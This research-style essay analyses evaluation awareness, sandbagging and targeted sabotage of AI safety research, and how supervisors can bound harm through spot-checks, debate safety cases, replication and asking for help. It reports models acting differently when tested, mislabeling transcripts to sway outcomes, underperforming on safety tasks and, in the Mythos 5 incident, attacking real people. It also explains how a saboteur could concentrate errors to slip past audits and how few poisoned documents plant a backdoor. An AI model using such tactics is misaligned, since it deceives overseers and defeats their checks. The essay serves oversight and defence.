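A model can recognise every test and still behave the same way in all of them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, and a supervisor would need both estimates to correct a test result.

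The simplest experiment is to give a model the same task with and without a note that it is a test. peralice did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. The note cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that such a note greatly reduced how much models' own values biased their answers.

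OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling agents about the evaluation made no significant difference to their performance. Telling them what it was testing did, and a wrong description shifted their performance in the opposite direction from a correct one. The first finding is hard to interpret, because being tested may not affect the agents, or they may already have assumed they were being tested.

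Other evidence is just as mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning about being tested had little effect on openly available models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also accompany worse behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated.

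Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. If the models had been behaving well only when tested, they would have done better in the tests.

A supervisor can make the same comparison to look for sandbagging. If a system repairs difficult programs for its users every day but fails to repair easier ones on a test, its daily work is independent evidence that it has the ability. The comparison is harder to make for the capabilities that worry safety testers most, such as helping someone build a weapon, because a system may have no legitimate work that would reveal them.

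## Judging spot-checks of an AI that might sabotage selected work

An AI system usually has to get many questions wrong to hide an ability on a test, but it can sabotage real work with far fewer errors. A system that helps with safety research might do thousands of tasks well and falsify the one result that a company uses to decide whether to release a new model.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* lists "diffuse sandbagging" and "targeted sabotage" of safety research as separate pathways to catastrophic harm, and Anthropic kept the distinction in its later report on Claude Mythos Preview. Slowing down a whole research programme takes a lot of poor work, so random checks have many chances to detect it, but they may have only one chance to detect a targeted attack.

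### When average performance is enough

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't do serious damage. A supervisor in such a setting doesn't have to worry about single errors. An AI that sorts a company's post is roughly in this position, since a few misdirected letters do little harm.

In a low-stakes setting, the supervisor can keep scoring the system's actual decisions and retraining it on them. When a new kind of letter arrives, the system may sort it badly until retraining corrects the mistake. These errors do little harm because no single decision matters much. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to foresee every tricky case, and only the system's average performance over a long period matters.

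The formal version uses two quantities. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can lose, and let L be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The system can then lose up to ρL before a correction takes effect. Over T decisions, the goal is to do worse than a well-behaved system by no more than a constant times

ρ × L × √T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks. With ρ = 1, L = 10 and a constant of 1, the limit on total loss is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions (0.1 per decision) and 10,000 after a million (0.01 per decision).

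If one decision can lose a million, however, the limit after 10,000 decisions is a billion, which is too high to be useful. The guarantee helps only if ρL is small compared with everything at stake. Faster retraining reduces L, but L can't fall below one decision, so it can't help when a single decision does all the damage.

The argument also assumes that the supervisor scores decisions correctly and that the system can't interfere with its own retraining. The √T limit has been proved only for learning problems with a simple mathematical structure, and is a reasonable guess for neural networks. Even in a low-stakes setting, thousands of small decisions could add up to a disaster if people can't tell that they are bad.

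### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's idea to AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In the paper's scenario, an AI company sends research questions to an AI agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

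People may not be able to judge such work directly, so the company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a model that imitates human judges picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. Under the rules, honest answers should earn the most reward.

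The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of wrong outputs below a limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. With that share of its outputs wrong, the system still can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

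Each claim could fail. A system might avoid winning strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. This behavior is related to sandbagging, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule it out. A debater might also win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a practical amount of time. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the case isn't strong with current techniques.

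Ordinary spot-checks could provide some of the evidence for ε. A supervisor who finds no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen outputs can be about 95% confident that no more than 0.1% are wrong, provided the checks detect errors. In the debate scheme, the company evaluates every answer and action, so any remaining errors are ones that debate does not detect. In both cases, ε limits only how many outputs are wrong, so the errors could be in any of them.

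### The same error rate, very different damage

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs and ε is 0.1%, so up to 100 of them can be wrong. Suppose also that an error in any of ten particular outputs would do 1,000 units of harm, and an error in any other would do one.

If the 100 errors fall at random, there is about a 1% chance that one of them hits an important output, and the expected harm is about 110 units. If the system chooses its errors, it can falsify all ten important outputs and 90 others, which does 10,090 units of harm at the same 0.1% error rate.

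| | Errors fall at random | System chooses the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten outputs can do 1,000 units of harm, the rest 1 | 110 | 10,090 |
| No output can do more than 1 unit | 100 | 100 |

Only the low-stakes condition, in the bottom row, makes the two cases equally harmless. Lowering the error rate instead does little against a saboteur. Cutting ε to 0.01% allows ten errors instead of 100, which reduces the expected harm from random errors to about 11. But a saboteur needs only ten errors to falsify the important outputs, so the harm from chosen errors falls by less than 1%, to 10,000.

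Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it can, and then ask how many bad actions an unacceptable outcome would require. They call this number Z, and it is the same as k*, the smallest harmful number. The company has to show that the agent is very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run.

For example, suppose a run consists of 2,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 10. The agent takes two bad actions per run on average. If errors occur independently, it takes ten or more in about one run in 20,000.

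A saboteur's errors needn't be independent, though. Over 50 runs, the limit allows 100 bad actions. The agent could take ten in each of ten runs and none in the other 40, which would sabotage a fifth of the runs while keeping the average at 0.1%. It could do this without passing messages between runs, just by behaving differently on certain questions, such as those about its own safety. The company therefore needs ε to hold within each run, including the runs a saboteur would care about most.

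In the safety case, continued training is meant to keep the error rate down, and resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from accumulating between runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating.

### Is research in a sandbox low-stakes?

Buhl and colleagues argue that it plausibly is. The agent can affect the outside world only by escaping or through what it sends back. Resets limit how many actions it can coordinate, and training removes the bad actions that debate catches. The questions exclude value judgements, and the argument assumes that the system isn't *extremely* superhuman.

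All of this restricts what the agent can do, but not what people do with the answer. Suppose the company asks for a paper on whether a new model has a dangerous tendency, and will release the model if the answer is no. One false paper can then decide the release, so k* is 1 when counted in papers, however well the company has sealed the datacentre.

The safety case includes an extra check for targeted sabotage. The company trains a version of the model to examine papers, runs a debate about each paper n times, and uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently has a 50% chance of missing a false claim, ten debates will all miss it about once in 1,000 times. But repetition doesn't help if a saboteur finds a false claim that the judge always accepts. Buhl and colleagues mention a similar danger, that a paper might mislead without making any technically false statement.

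They also suggest that human judges may make fewer mistakes about severe errors, in which case the errors that slip through would mostly be harmless. This is plausible for glaring dangers, but less so if the system deliberately chooses errors that people tend to miss.

Buhl and colleagues themselves expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, because a few errors could do the damage before retraining could help. They hope that early advanced systems, used under careful conditions, could do low-stakes research that helps make later systems safe. Whether that research is low-stakes depends partly on the company, which can decide never to let a single paper determine whether a system is released.

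### How many corruptions a false result takes

Producing a false conclusion often takes more than one false output. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes attempts to change the conclusions of machine-learning experiments. Most failed at first because modern experiments often lead to the same conclusion despite small changes in individual design decisions, even if the numbers shift slightly. A saboteur may then need many corruptions that all push the results in the same direction.

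Suppose a company has an AI system label 200 test conversations with a new model, and will release the model if fewer than ten are labeled harmful. If 30 are actually harmful, the system has to mislabel at least 21 of them to get the model released, so k* is 21. A supervisor who rereads 26 random conversations has a 95% chance of reading at least one that was mislabeled. The example isn't far-fetched, since Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that frontier models mislabeled transcripts to influence later outcomes in some simulated high-stakes situations.

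If the system also adds up the labels, it can label all 200 correctly and report one false total, which brings k* back to 1. The supervisor can easily prevent this by doing the addition. So k*, the smallest harmful number, depends on which steps the supervisor gives the system.

Replication can make it even harder for a saboteur to get a dangerous model released. If the company releases a model only when three separate studies all find it safe, the saboteur has to corrupt all three. But the same rule makes it easier to block a safe model, since one false warning is enough. The studies also need different people or unrelated AI systems, because three copies of the same system might all falsify the result.

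*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rerunning important experiments with slight variations, so that a corrupted result would have to look plausible in every version. Rerunning everything would be expensive, but as with value-weighted checks, the company can concentrate on the few studies that decisions depend on.

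| The saboteur's aim | Smallest harmful number (k*) |
|---|---|
| A false "safe" from one study, with the system reporting the total | 1 false total |
| The same, with the company adding up the labels | 21 false labels |
| A false "safe" when three separate studies must agree | 3 false studies |
| A false warning under the same rule | 1 false study |
| Slower progress across a research programme | Many poor outputs |

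A saboteur may also need to predict which results will matter and what an honest experiment would find, since it gains nothing by falsifying a result that would have suited it anyway. Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the main results of six experiments. About 40% of the predictions were fully correct, 28% partly correct and 33% wrong. Ten AI models did about as well, with between 34% and 47% of their predictions fully correct.

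This makes sabotage harder to plan, but not necessarily harder to carry out. Shenoy and colleagues point out that a saboteur can adjust its plan as results come in, or simply do poor work. It also takes little foresight to see that a study will matter if the question is whether to release a model. Poor predictions make the supervisor's job harder too, because a surprising result is only weak evidence of tampering.

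### Poisoned training data

An AI system that helps prepare training data could try to corrupt later models, which Anthropic lists as another pathway to catastrophic harm. Earlier research on data poisoning by outside attackers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more documents, so the attacker must poison more of them.

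In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. They trained models of several sizes, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. The models otherwise behaved normally, so ordinary tests could miss the hidden behaviour.

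The smallest number of poisoned documents that does harm therefore stayed roughly the same as the collection grew. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents, a random sample has to cover about 1.2% of the collection, which is 120,000 documents out of ten million, or 12 million out of a billion.

When an attacker wants to make the whole model worse, the damage depends on the share of the training data it poisons. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how well models predict clean text after training on partly corrupted data, and found that the loss of quality rose roughly as a power of that share. If an attacker has to poison 1% of the documents to do the damage it wants, 300 random checks will find at least one of them 95% of the time, however large the collection is.

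The figure of 250 documents applies to the few simple behaviours that Souly and colleagues planted, and more complex ones may take more. Further training on clean data weakened one of the behaviours, and the study didn't test whether any would survive the safety training that companies normally add. Still, the study shows that a small percentage of bad data can be falsely reassuring.

### When an audit covers the right project but misses the sabotage

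Even a supervisor who examines every project may not recognise the sabotaged one. Shenoy and colleagues gave human auditors complete records of AI safety research projects, but the auditors generally could not reliably tell sabotaged projects from honest ones.

A check's tendency to miss errors matters most when there is only one error to find. If auditors recognise a sabotaged project one time in four, a saboteur who corrupts a single project escapes 75% of the time, even when the company audits every project.

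False alarms add to the difficulty, because honest research also contains mistakes. If one of 1,000 projects is sabotaged and audits wrongly flag a tenth of the honest ones, auditing them all produces about 100 false alarms, and the sabotaged project probably won't be flagged. A flag is therefore a better reason to repeat an experiment than to accuse the system that ran it.

The company might instead hope that its system never sabotages anything. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models opportunities to sabotage safety research without prompting them to. According to Shenoy and colleagues, none of the models started sabotage in the deployments tested, though some continued sabotage already under way.

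Clean trials are good evidence against frequent sabotage but much weaker evidence against rare, selective sabotage. For example, 300 clean trials rule out only sabotage rates above about 1%. A system that sabotages one task in 100,000 would almost certainly pass all 300.

Broad underperformance is easier to detect than sabotage of selected work. Shenoy and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when they were framed as safety research than when they weren't. Comparing averages can reveal this pattern, but one false result would barely change an average.

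### Asking for help before it is too late

If a single decision can do irreparable harm, the supervisor needs to limit the chance of disaster across all decisions, not the average error. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its chance of getting through all 10,000 without one is only about 37%, even though its average error is very low.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, so a learner can try everything and see what works. They instead let the learner ask a mentor what to do in the current situation, as an AI doctor might ask the human doctor who supervises it.

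The method combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a test for unfamiliarity. Before taking an action, the learner looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If there isn't one, it asks the mentor. The method works only if an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

But Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would always avoid one. If the mentor's decisions follow a pattern simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero over time.

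The rate of asking can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the proven upper limit on that rate shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. Ignoring other factors, a million decisions reduce the limit to a tenth of its starting value when n is 1, but only to about 72% when n is 10. In practice, the learner may ask less often than the limit allows.

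In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to settings where actions permanently change later situations. They proved that the learner can achieve good results while needing help less and less often, again by applying what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

These guarantees suit a learner that may not know an action is dangerous but follows the rule about asking. A saboteur would know the action is dangerous and wouldn't ask, so the company can't let the system decide when to seek help. The company can instead list irreversible actions in advance, such as releasing a model, and block each one until a person approves it. That person still needs sound evidence. If all of it comes from the suspected system, one false result can lead to approval, so someone else should first repeat the studies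 behind the decision.
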